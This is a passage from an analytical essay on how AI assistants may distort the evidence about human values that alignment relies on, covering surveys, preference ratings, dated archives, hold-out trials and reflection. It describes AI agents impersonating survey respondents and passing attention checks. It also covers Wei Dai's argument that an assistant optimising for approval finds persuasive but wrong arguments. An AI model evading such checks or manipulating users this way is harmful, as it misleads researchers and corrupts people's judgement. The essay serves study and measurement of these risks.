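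The trial would still miss any effect that both versions share. Measuring such an effect requires a hold-out group, but people in it could switch to a competitor's product, and the developer wouldn't know unless they said so. A company might hesitate to publish evidence that its product changes people's values, so the results would be more credible if it registered its plans in advance and let outside researchers do the analysis.

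## Ratings, surveys and other data collected on purpose

A developer who distrusts published text and conversation logs could ask people what they value, by polling the public or paying raters to compare answers. The developer would then choose the people and the questions, but assistants could still affect the results in three ways. An AI might answer in a person's place (substitution). The interface or interviewer might shift a person's answer as she gives it (elicitation). Or she might sincerely report a view that an assistant has already changed (history).

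### Answers from an AI

Early evidence of substitution came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. Around the start of June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers there a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They received 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers. To estimate how many came from ChatGPT, they trained a classifier on human summaries from a 2019 study and on 320 that they had generated themselves with ChatGPT. In tests, the classifier was right 99 per cent of the time.

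The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 summaries (46 per cent) as synthetic at a confidence threshold of 50 per cent, and 15 (33 per cent) at a threshold of 98 per cent. With so few summaries, the margin of error is wide, and the lower estimate could be from 20 to 45 per cent. Keystroke records supported the labels, though. At the 98 per cent threshold, the classifier labelled all five summaries that workers typed without pasting as human. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared little wording with the original abstract, it labelled 10 as synthetic.

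Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these figures may not apply to ticking a box or choosing between two answers. Asking workers not to use a language model does not stop all of them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) cites a later study by Veselovsky's group in which up to 24 per cent still used one. According to TechRound's report on *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), nearly a third of about 800 people on the survey platform Prolific said they had used AI for at least some survey answers, most often because it helped them express their thoughts.

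An AI agent can also complete a whole survey by itself. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one that answered as an invented person and remembered its earlier answers. The agent passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. For seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents, Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

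This result shows what an agent can do but doesn't measure how many agents take surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that a real agent would also have to join a survey panel, build up a credible account history and avoid suspicion across many surveys. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer.

Two sets of measurements from 2026 differ. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11 to 16 per cent of MTurk responses and at most 1 per cent elsewhere, and the detected responses looked more like those of old-fashioned bots than of language models. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. The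 tool made no mistakes on 125 AI-completed surveys and 124 human ones, but Westwood points out that outside researchers can't test it.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published their tests in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* and tried them on 211 people in person. Five of the tests caught commercial agents, and only 2.4 per cent of the people failed any of the five. Online, the failure rate was 6 per cent on Prolific, which was not significantly different from the rate in person. It was about 9 to 20 per cent on the next five platforms and 41 per cent on MTurk.

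The higher rates may partly reflect what the tests detect. One of the five tests flags unusual typing or pasting, and Zhang and colleagues note that people who paste in text or look up answers could also fail. The Prolific-funded study also used people with high approval ratings, who may be more reliable than average. Both studies found that the problem was worst on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

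Substitution can change the values a survey appears to find. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. Without the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. But some of those responses might have come from people who use AI and sincerely approve of it, and deleting them would remove a real opinion.

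### Questions that shape the answer

People can also answer differently even when they want the same thing. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with comparisons like those used to train reward models. Participants learned the rules of a simple game, in which a vehicle crosses a grid, and how many points each event was worth, so the researchers knew which goal everyone was working from. Participants then compared pairs of short paths.

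In one such game, each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose the vehicle starts four moves from the goal. On path A, it makes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. On path B, it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3, and ends one move from the goal.

Two raters can both want the vehicle to score as highly as possible and still disagree about A and B. A rater who counts the points scored so far should prefer A, while one who judges how well the vehicle is playing should prefer B, because A has given up 4 points compared with the best route. Under the standard formula for comparison ratings, the first rater has an 88 per cent chance of choosing A and the second has a 2 per cent chance.

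Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that they could move people towards either rule. They could do this by showing the relevant number beside each path, even without telling people to use it, or by training people to calculate it. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others. Training didn't always carry over to a new game, perhaps because the harder rule tired people out.

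The researchers wanted to improve reward learning. Reward models are built on an assumption about how people compare options, and what they learn is often more accurate when people do compare options that way. Influencing people while collecting their preferences can therefore improve the data. But the researchers could check the learned rewards against the game's true ones, and there is no equivalent check for what residents want from a street.

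A chatbot that interviews people can influence them more directly. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people texted a chatbot called Day for about a month. An AI then described each person's values based on the conversations, answered new moral questions in their voice and filled in the Schwartz questionnaire on their behalf. After seeing the results in a two-hour interview, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. In a blind comparison, five preferred the AI's chart of their values to the one based on their own questionnaire answers.

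Those five may have recognised something the questionnaire missed, or the AI's portrait may have been persuasive but inaccurate. Across the group, the AI overestimated how much people valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. If many people accepted such portraits as accurate, their later answers could shift in the same direction. The study examined how people experienced the portraits, not whether their values changed. Its participants were mostly in their early twenties and came from the researchers' own networks.

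The conversations could also influence later answers. Day told one participant "you've lost touch with your own preferences". Survey interviewers normally avoid offering such interpretations, because someone who accepts one may describe herself differently in her next answer.

This kind of influence can affect even researchers. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, a researcher labelled the values in 1,500 people's descriptions of how AI should behave. She had already seen a language model's labels and noted that they had made her more alert to requests for obedience.

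A developer can measure some elicitation effects by randomly giving raters different wordings or layouts. If 70 per cent choose an answer under one wording and 55 per cent under another, the wording affects their choices. The comparison doesn't show which figure better represents what people value.

### Sincere answers with a history

Suppose a pollster visits the shopkeeper at home two years after her dispute with the council. There is no computer in the room, the pollster checks her identity, and she reads each question carefully. She says councils should try changes for six months before making them permanent, and she now believes this. Identity checks and attention tests can establish that she is the person answering and that she has read the question, but they can't show that the idea first came from an assistant.

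Identity checks can fail even against substitution. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three filters on a Pew Research Center survey of 11,114 US adults from November 2024. One filter used trap questions, such as whether respondents had visited the International Space Station, which 10 per cent said they had done. Removing everyone who failed a trap question cut the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions from 7 to 1 per cent.

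Another filter, which kept only people whose names and addresses matched voter records, raised that share to 12 per cent. Many honest people had declined to give their details, while some fraudulent respondents had given details that matched a voter, possibly someone else. Trap questions catch careless or dishonest people as well as bots, but Westwood's results suggest that a capable agent could pass many of them.

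Mercer says that polls of people recruited offline at random are generally immune to fraudulent respondents. Such polls give a value learner better data, but they don't remove the influence that AI assistants have already had on people's views. In the earlier survey example, even a perfect random sample would find 46 per cent support instead of 40.

Waiting before asking might help if an assistant's effect is brief, like the shift after a neutral chat that faded within minutes, but not if the effect lasts. Rilla and colleagues use "residual spillover" to mean the effects of AI use on what people later do without it. They cite evidence that brief use of a language model can reduce the variety of people's ideas and hinder their later unassisted work. They also warn that strict controls can make participants suspect that AI is involved in a study and behave differently, so efforts to prevent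 substitution can introduce an elicitation effect.

### One comparison rating

All three routes can affect a single comparison rating. Suppose the prompt is a request for a letter objecting to a cycle lane. If a real user wrote it, her past use of assistants may have influenced it, since people learn what to ask assistants for. If a model wrote it in place of a user, substitution has already occurred.

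A model then produces two answers, a blunt letter about deliveries and a polite one that ends by proposing a trial period. This way of eliciting preferences limits what raters can express, because they can choose only between the answers they see. If both letters proposed a trial, raters could not reject that idea by choosing between them.

Any of the routes may affect a rater's choice. She might ask a chatbot to choose for her. The wording of the question might influence her, since "Which letter is more constructive?" probably favours the trial more than "Which letter would you send?" Or years of reading AI-written letters might have led her to prefer proposals like this one.

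The reward model receives the choice but not the reason for it. Training adjusts the two letters' scores to reduce the loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the chosen letter. If the scores start equal, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, whether the choice came from a careful rater or a chatbot.

The table shows what the reward model would learn from 100 raters who would have split evenly without any influence. The numbers are invented.

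| Situation | Choose blunt letter | Choose trial letter | Learned difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Ten raters let a chatbot choose, and it always picks the trial | 45 | 55 | 0.20 |
| The question also persuades five raters to switch | 40 | 60 | 0.41 |
| Earlier assistant use has also changed five raters' minds | 35 | 65 | 0.62 |
| Checks then remove the ten chatbot choices | 35 | 55 | 0.45 |

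Even perfect checks for substitution would leave most of the error, because the remaining 90 choices all come from real people who paid attention.

### What researchers record about AI use

Researchers who collect answers online now often document how they try to exclude AI-generated ones. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* notes that MTurk and Prolific forbid participants to use AI to complete studies. In one 2026 study, *Cognitive underpinnings of malevolent creativity*, researchers told participants not to use chatbots and restricted copying and pasting. In another, *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life*, researchers asked participants to type a highlighted word exactly as shown, and excluded 69 of 509 for getting it wrong or leaving it blank. The test was meant to remove inattentive answers as well as AI-generated ones, so the number excluded doesn't show how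 many participants used AI.

Pew also labels suspected AI text. Its 2024 survey asked respondents what they would like politicians to know about their situation, which is close to what a value learner would ask. Mercer reports that reviewers judged that AI had probably written 1 per cent of the answers. Those answers had an obvious style, and he acknowledges that the reviewers may have missed subtler ones.

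Preference datasets have the same problem. The descriptions that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied come from PRISM, a collection of answers from English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. The question includes two instructions to write in one's own words, which may discourage substitution. But Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale think the answers probably also reflect people's familiarity with AI and what they had recently seen in the media.

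These practices mainly concern what happens while someone is answering. Rilla and colleagues list ten measures against AI involvement, including hidden instructions that only software would read, typing records and live interviews, but none of them records how much a participant has used assistants in the past. A survey could ask which assistants people use, how often and for what, so that later researchers could at least compare heavy users with light ones. Most respondents could probably answer that, even if, like the shopkeeper, they couldn't say which of their opinions an assistant had suggested.

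## Older records and other ways to recover the evidence

The argument's fourth premise is that nobody can remove an assistant's influence from value data afterwards. To get around this, a developer could try using records from before assistants existed, marking text that assistants helped to write, keeping some people away from assistants, or estimating the influence and subtracting it.

### Records from before late 2022

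Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people began comparing older web pages to low-background steel. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and since the first nuclear explosions in 1945 the gas has carried traces of radioactive material into the metal. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore sought out older steel, some of it from warships the German navy scuttled after the First World War.

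Unlike old steel, old text is not used up when developers use it. A developer can copy an archive from 2021 any number of times, and nothing written since then overwrites it. If a developer trains a model on mixed data and later distrusts the recent part, it can delete that part and train a new model on the rest. Background radiation fell after a 1963 treaty restricted nuclear tests, and new steel is now clean enough for most purposes, but there is no reason to expect a similar recovery in text while people keep using assistants.

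The date an archive copied a page matters more than the date on the page, because someone may have used an assistant in 2024 to rewrite a page dated 2019. Archivists can make later changes detectable by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the whole collection. If anyone alters even one character, the recomputed hash will almost certainly differ.

Researchers have also trained language models only on text from before a chosen date. Many do this to test forecasting, since asking a model to predict a stock market crash is not a fair test if its training text describes the crash, but a value learner could use the same method. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, and the training text for those with cutoffs up to 2022 predates ChatGPT. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model trained on 260 billion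 tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) does the same for Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) for classical Chinese.

A date cutoff is hard to enforce. A book from 1925 may include a preface added in 1960, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong year, as The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains. Levine and colleagues filtered out many such texts, but talkie still contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

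Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' credits from their training text. They then measured how unexpected historical events were to their model by the number of bits it needed to encode each byte of an event's description. This number rose for events after the cutoff but stayed fairly flat for a modern model. This suggests that the cutoff mostly worked, though an average can't rule out individual leaks.

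Modern assistants can also influence a dated model when developers turn it into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade talkie's answers, and after this training an earlier, smaller version answered in the numbered lists typical of web articles. Luo and colleagues were more careful and built every answer from words in a pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the", but Claude Opus still wrote the questions for their first 1,000 examples.

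These models are also less capable than modern ones, partly because software makes mistakes when it transcribes old print. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30 per cent of the performance of training on human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. An archive of web pages from the 2010s would largely avoid transcription errors because its text was always digital. But *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which covers models with cutoffs of 1999 and later, states that any time limit reduces performance.

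### What the archives leave out

Archives represent some people much better than others. Almost 98 per cent of the text that Luo and colleagues used comes from one collection of digitised Harvard Library books. Proceedings of the Old Bailey, a London court where people who never published anything might appear as witnesses, make up 0.07 per cent. The 2021 web includes far more people, but little from those who were offline or wrote only in private.

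Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, caution that a dated model's answers do not establish what people of its period believed. Old surveys are better evidence if the pollsters chose representative samples. Some, such as the World Values Survey, have repeated questions over many years. But surveys cover only what someone thought to ask at the time.

A cutoff also gives only the latest possible date for a view. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* notes that talkie may name Herbert Hoover as the current US president in one answer and James Buchanan, who left office in 1861, in another. A learner that treated a 2022 archive as a single body of evidence could similarly mix the values of 1995 with those of 2021.

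Archives contain no opinions on questions that arose later, such as how much money a personal agent may spend without asking. A dated model can answer such questions, but only by extrapolating from old text. Talking to such a model can also change people's views. In an experiment by Yakura and colleagues with 240 people, those who interacted with talkie, a dated model, became less inclined than those who used a current model to think people were more moral in the past. A developer who asked people to reflect on their values with a dated model's help would therefore introduce another influence on their views.

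Old records also preserve values that people have since rejected. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie can produce offensive answers for this reason. A learner that relied indefinitely on a 2022 archive would hold people to their past values, as the personal assistants do in the models of the feedback loop.

### Projecting old values forward

A developer might try to start from people's values in 2022 and estimate what they would be now without assistants. If this worked, it would turn the historical baseline into the counterfactual one.

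Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a test of such methods, from 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each of nine centuries, they trained two models to stand in for the people of the time and used 5,104 questions to measure the models' values. An algorithm then learns the stand-ins' preferences one century at a time. It has to match the current century's values in one task and come close to those of later centuries in another. A third task simulates the feedback loop by training a stand-in partly on the algorithm's output.

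The projections work on one question at a time. A preference for answer A counts as +1 and a preference for answer B as −1. A straight-line projection to the next century is

next century = 2 × current − previous

If people preferred B in the 18th century and A in the 19th, the projection for the 20th is 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3, a strong preference for A. Qiu and colleagues also tried a curve that looks two centuries ahead. By the formula in their appendix, it gives

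two centuries ahead = 6 × current − 8 × previous + 3 × the century before that

Suppose A means rejecting a cruel practice that people accepted in the 17th century but rejected in the 18th and 19th. The projection for the 21st century is 6 − 8 − 3 = −5, a strong return to accepting it. A curve fitted to one lasting change of mind can therefore predict a reversal that has no basis in the history.

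The algorithm that best anticipated later centuries made no projection and adopted the latest values. It scored 31.7, compared with 31.3 for the best straight-line projection and 30.1 for the best curved one. With a different training method, the curved projection did best. These results are exploratory, according to Qiu and colleagues, so they do not show which approach is better.

The stand-ins may also be poor substitutes for people of the past. Each is a version of Llama 3, a modern model, trained further on text from one century. Another modern model, Mistral-7B, first cleaned that text and put older English into modern English. The 13th-century stand-in's answer to a question about God and the king was that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king God's appointee, which sounds more like an encyclopaedia than a medieval writer.

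Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that further training of this kind can produce period prose that fools an automated judge but not human readers. They tentatively conclude that reliable simulations may require models trained on period text from the start. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent and that the texts are mostly in English.

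Projection also handles new moral ideas poorly. It can strengthen or weaken a preference already in the data, but Qiu and colleagues think much moral progress came from concepts nobody had used before. Even a method that worked well on earlier centuries would be hard to check for the years after 2022, because there is no real history of those years without assistants to compare its projections with.

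### Marking assisted text

For newer text, developers and publishers could record where an assistant was involved. One kind of watermark uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half before each word, and makes the assistant slightly more likely to choose from one half. In 200 words of text without the watermark, about 100 would come from the favoured halves, give or take 14. If 140 do, coincidence is very unlikely, and anyone with the key can identify the text as assisted. But rewriting weakens the watermark, short messages contain too little of it, and some developers may not add one.

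A word processor's edit history can reveal more. If the shopkeeper had typed a paragraph about deliveries before asking for help, the history would preserve it, and a learner could compare her version with the final letter. But the history would also contain sentences she deleted, which she may not want the council to read. If she retyped an AI draft, it would look like her own work. Asking people to disclose their use of AI is easier, but depends on their memory and honesty.

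These methods are most useful when a text says something that its author does not believe. They can't identify a belief that an assistant has changed. If the shopkeeper later proposes another trial period without any help, there is nothing to mark or disclose. The methods would also mark harmless help, so a developer who deleted every marked letter would lose some where an assistant had only corrected the spelling.

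### Keeping some people unassisted

Hold-out groups can measure changes in people's beliefs as well as in their writing. In the survey example, support for a policy is 50 per cent among users of an assistant and would be 40 per cent without its influence. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the levels of support in two randomly assigned groups, the number of people needed in each is about

7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

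The factor of 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent risk of finding one when there is none. Comparing 50 with 40 per cent requires 385 people per group, which is small for a survey.

The main threat is second-hand influence, which can raise support in the hold-out group as well.

| Support in the hold-out group | Difference from users | People needed per group | Error in the inferred baseline |
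|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 points | 385 | None |
| 44% | 6 points | About 1,080 | 4 points |
| 48% | 2 points | About 9,800 | 8 points |

Recruiting more people makes it possible to detect the smaller difference, but does not correct the baseline.

Some hold-outs will also use an assistant in secret, but this is easier to correct for. If a fifth of them do and respond as other users do, support among the hold-outs will be 42 per cent. The groups then differ by 80 percentage points in assistant use and by 8 points in support, so the full effect is 8 / 0.8, or 10 points. This correction requires an accurate count of the hold-outs who used an assistant.

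To estimate second-hand influence, researchers could vary the share of users from town to town. If support among non-users is 42 per cent in towns where 30 per cent of people use the assistant, and 44 per cent where 60 per cent do, a straight line through these points gives an estimate of 40 per cent for a town with no users. The real relationship may not be a straight line, though, and this design would miss influence that reaches every town through national newspapers. Because neighbours often share opinions, the study would also need more respondents, about 3.5 times as many with 50 per town and a correlation of only 0.05 between neighbours' answers.

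Surveying people who already choose not to use assistants would be much cheaper, but they may have held different opinions from the start. Suppose that without any assistant, support would be 44 per cent among the 60 per cent of people who choose to use one, and 34 per cent among the rest. Overall support would still be 40 per cent. If the assistant then raises support among its users to 50 per cent, users and non-users differ by 16 points, although the assistant caused only 6 of them. Treating the non-users as the baseline would also put the population's original support at 34 per cent instead of 40.

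Researchers can adjust for differences they have recorded, such as age and education, but people may avoid assistants because they distrust companies or enjoy writing, and those traits could affect their values too. As more people start using assistants, the remaining non-users may become even less typical. Random assignment avoids this problem, but half of the participants have to do without a useful tool, perhaps for years.

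### Estimating the influence and subtracting it

If trials show how strongly an assistant affects people, a learner can correct records from people who were never in a trial. In the survey example, *u* is the share of people who use the assistant and *m* is the share of opposing users it converts. Rearranging the earlier equation gives

true support = (observed support − *u* × *m*) / (1 − *u* × *m*)

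The figures from that example give a result of 40 per cent. If trials show only that the assistant converts between one in twelve and one in four opposing users, true support could be anywhere from about 36 to 43 per cent. Each assistant has its own *u* and *m*, and both may change with every new version. *m* also depends on the topic.

Researchers could make this correction in 20 years only if developers and survey firms start keeping records now, because researchers can't detect the effect from survey totals alone. Developers would need to record how many people used each version of an assistant, broken down by date, place and age group. They would also need to keep retired models and the hidden instructions that shaped their answers, so that researchers could find out what advice a shopkeeper would have received in 2026. Survey firms would need to record each respondent's use of assistants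 alongside their answers.

Someone would also have to run randomised trials while each version of an assistant is in use, because a stored model can reproduce the advice but not how people reacted to it at the time. Readers in 2046 might find the same advice old-fashioned and ignore it.

Even a perfect correction would correct only the totals. It could show how many residents would have wanted a trial period if they hadn't used an assistant, but not whether the shopkeeper was one of them. It would also remove changes of opinion that people had made for good reasons, unless the developer had some way of deciding which changes to keep.

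### What is lost and what becomes more expensive

The fourth premise is too strong as a general claim, because older records survive and trials can still measure much of the influence on adults. But the evidence gets harder to recover the longer researchers wait. Libraries could still collect and scan letters and diaries from before 2022, though people throw some away every year. Hold-out trials need about four times as many participants each time second-hand influence halves the difference between the groups.

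Some evidence is already lost. Few people recorded their views on a question before first asking an assistant about it, and the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues suggests that their memories of those views would be unreliable. If a developer deletes an old model that nobody tested in a trial, researchers may never learn how it affected its users.

The clearest permanent loss is evidence about the values of people who have not yet grown up. Suppose that in 2045 researchers want to know what 20-year-olds would value if they had grown up without assistants. Taking assistants away from half of them for a year would measure the effect of stopping, not the effect of growing up without them. People who reached adulthood before ChatGPT would be over 40 and would differ from 20-year-olds in many other ways. Any 20-year-olds who had never used an assistant would probably come from families or communities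 that had rejected the technology, and would not represent the rest.

A fair comparison would have required researchers to assign children at random to use an assistant or not, before any of them had used one. Even then, the unassisted children would have had parents, teachers and friends who used one. Once a whole generation has grown up with assistants, researchers cannot create the missing comparison group, however much funding they have.

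## Whether ambitious alignment needs uninfluenced data

The fifth premise is that a system meant to serve people's long-term values has to learn from evidence about their unassisted values. Losing that evidence for a whole generation harms ambitious alignment only if this premise is true. Anyone who accepts it still has to explain what developers should do differently.

### How a small bias grows

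An ambitious learner has to judge situations that its data do not cover. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. People care about much more than their behaviour can show, so an AI has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample. A small bias in that sample can become large when the AI generalizes beyond it.

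Suppose a learner estimates how long residents want to try out a change to their street before making it permanent. Without assistants, residents want 2 months for a change of size 1 and 4 months for a change of size 3. A straight line through these points predicts 11 months for a change of size 10, such as a redesign for vehicles that do not exist yet. If people instead write about small changes unaided but use an assistant for larger ones, and its suggestions add a month to their answers at size 3, the data points become 2 and 5 months and the line predicts 15.5 months. The 1-month error in the data causes a 4.5-month error in the prediction.

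In general, if an assistant adds *b*₁ to the answers at size *x*₁ and *b*₂ at size *x*₂, the error at size *x* is

*b*₁ + (*b*₂ − *b*₁) × (*x* − *x*₁) / (*x*₂ − *x*₁)

The bias grows because it differs between the two sizes. If the assistant had added a month at both, the error would have stayed at one month.

However, uninfluenced data can mislead a learner too. If residents never want a trial longer than 6 months, the line through their unassisted answers is already 5 months too high at size 10. A sensible learner would ask people about the new vehicles rather than extrapolate so far beyond its data. But those people will have used assistants, so their answers would replace the line's error with whatever influence they have absorbed.

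De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a rational structure, which lets an AI infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. For example, a learner that knows the shopkeeper wants her business to survive, and that the business depends on deliveries, can predict that she will oppose any street plan that stops them. This structure could help the learner limit the effect of an assistant's influence. If the assistant only convinced her that trials protect small shops, the learner could trace her request to that belief and check whether it is true. But the structure could also spread errors from one value to others. If the assistant made her care less about her neighbours, everything the learner inferred from that value would be wrong as well.

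### Helpful systems that corrupt values

Asking people again works only if their judgement is still sound. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argues that even an AI aligned with its users could unintentionally corrupt their values. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause mistakes. Dai sees no reason to think human values lack similar weaknesses.

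An AI might give people new powers faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer them pleasures they could not resist. When a user asked for a moral argument, it might also produce one that was wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai points out that an AI trying to find out what someone most likes is in effect searching for adversarial examples to that person's values.

A simple model shows why searching harder makes this worse. Suppose the merit of an argument and the error in a person's rating of it vary independently, each following a bell curve with a typical spread of about one point. If an AI picks the argument she will rate highest, she will overrate it by about 1.1 points on average when it picks from 10 arguments and about 2.3 points when it picks from 1,000. The chosen argument's real merit rises by the same amount, so searching harder helps her, but it also makes her more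 overconfident in the argument it finds.

One reply is that people can check their intuitions by reasoning explicitly, which has worked in environments very different from the ones humans evolved in. Dai answers that reasoning may take a long time to reach the right conclusion, and that intuition and reasoning can fail together when people argue themselves into what they already want.

Dai's argument is an analogy without measurements, and it mostly concerns systems much more powerful than present assistants. But Dai's list *The Main Sources of AI Risk?* includes an October 2020 entry on the risk that persuasion tools or other narrow AI could badly damage a society's ability to work out what is true. If that happened, old records and new questions would not be enough, because the people interpreting the answers would also be reasoning badly.

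### Whether reflection would remove the influence

Ambitious alignment could do without uninfluenced data if people would shed an assistant's influence by thinking carefully. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes an AI that would work out where such thinking would lead. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed, and it would need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to prevent one.

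The AI would start from knowledge of people's minds, perhaps a complete readout of their brains, so it would not need the shopkeeper's letter or her survey answers. This removes much of the case for the fifth premise as stated. But her mind would include any lasting effects assistants had on her.

Each part of the proposal would correct a different kind of influence. Knowing more would remove factual errors she picked up from an assistant. Thinking for longer would probably lead her to the objections missing from a one-sided case for trial periods. Becoming more like the person she wishes she were is less dependable, because an assistant may have changed that wish. Growing up further with other people would help if they had been influenced differently, but her neighbours may have used the same assistant.

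Whether reflection from an influenced starting point leads to the same view as reflection from an uninfluenced one depends on how reflection works. Suppose it draws everyone towards 5 on a ten-point scale, and each round of thinking halves the remaining distance. If an assistant has moved someone from 4 to 4.4, this 0.4-point difference will shrink to less than 0.001 points after ten rounds.

Now suppose reflection is path dependent, so that where people end up depends on where they start. Everyone who starts below 5 ends at 2, and everyone who starts above 5 ends at 8. An assistant that moves someone from 4.8 to 5.2 then changes her considered view by 6 points. If it moves her from 3 to 3.4, her considered view doesn't change, because she still ends at 2.

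The effect on a whole population depends on how many people start near the dividing line. If people are spread evenly from 0 to 10, pushing everyone up by 0.4 points moves 4 per cent of them across the line and raises the average considered view by 0.24 points, which is less than the original push. If half start just below the line, the same push raises the average by 3 points. Path dependence would therefore matter most on questions where many people are nearly undecided, which may also be where assistants can most easily change people's minds.

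Yudkowsky allows for unpredictable reflection, which he calls spread. Where people's wishes could plausibly develop in several directions, he says the AI should keep their options open and wait for them to decide. This would protect the person at 5.2 if chance events during reflection could easily carry her back across the line. But if chance events could move her by only 0.1 points, the AI would confidently predict that she would end at 8, and it would have no sign that she would have ended just as firmly at 2 if she had never used an assistant.

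Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* argues that an AI should not simply predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years and adopt that, because the AI would itself affect the answer. It instead proposes looking for changes that people could accept as progress, such as those that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding themselves better. This rules out some bad changes, but two people could both change in these ways and still end up with different values.

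Nobody knows how far people's views would converge through real reflection. Yudkowsky leaves open the related question of whether different reasonable definitions of volition would lead to the same final definition. Researchers could test a modest version of the first question by randomly assigning people to assistants that favour opposite sides of an issue, then giving everyone the same balanced information and several weeks to discuss it. If the gap between the groups' views closed, that would be evidence that reflection can remove this kind of influence. If it stayed open, there would be more reason to give later value learners records from before people used the assistant.

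Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, suggests another way to get from imperfect evidence to better values. Developers would give an AI many simple signals of happiness, such as laughter, contented sighs, people's own reports and brain scans, and have it look for something that underlies them all. If an assistant had changed only how people describe their happiness, their reports would conflict with the other signals, but if it had changed what makes them happy, all the signals would agree and the AI would have nothing to correct.

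### Helping people with the next step

In his bootstrapping argument in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano questions whether an AI has to learn anyone's distant values. People with good assistants may be able to form and carry out sophisticated plans, so helping them with their short-term goals could be enough. Someone who wants a fairer city could ask an assistant to help her understand its traffic, then draft a plan, then test it. The assistant would not need a theory of fairness, because she would judge the result at each step.

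Christiano also argues that some short-term goals are useful whatever a person ultimately wants, such as keeping effective control of her AI systems, gaining resources, and understanding the world and her own wants better. An AI could pursue these with all its ingenuity, so its user would not necessarily fall behind people with more ambitious systems. The AI would need a sound concept of "meaningful control", but would not have to settle questions on which human intuitions conflict.

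The argument requires her to remain a good judge of her long-term goals, even if those goals change. Suppose each month of help shifts her goals by 0.02 points on a ten-point scale, always in the same direction. She is satisfied every month, and after ten years her goals have moved by 2.4 points. Bootstrapping has worked if success means achieving the goals she has at the end, but it has failed if success means achieving the goals she started with, even though the assistant did well at every task.

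Christiano's list of useful goals suggests a defence. An assistant that had learned that a user wants to understand her own wants would avoid confusing her about them, and might point out drift in them. An assistant learns little about that goal from ratings of single answers, so developers would have to train for it deliberately. Christiano expected narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems easier to control, but added that researchers did not yet understand the connection well.

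### Better evidence from assisted people

Assistants might even leave later value learners with better evidence. People often find it hard to say what they value, and their answers can be inconsistent. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An assistant could explain that these preferences are circular and ask again, and it could do this for millions of people on thousands of questions. This would be one form of the assisted deliberation that Christiano proposes.

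Having more data can outweigh some bias. If answers vary by *s* points from person to person and share a bias of *b*, the typical error in an average of *n* answers is

√(*b*² + *s*² / *n*)

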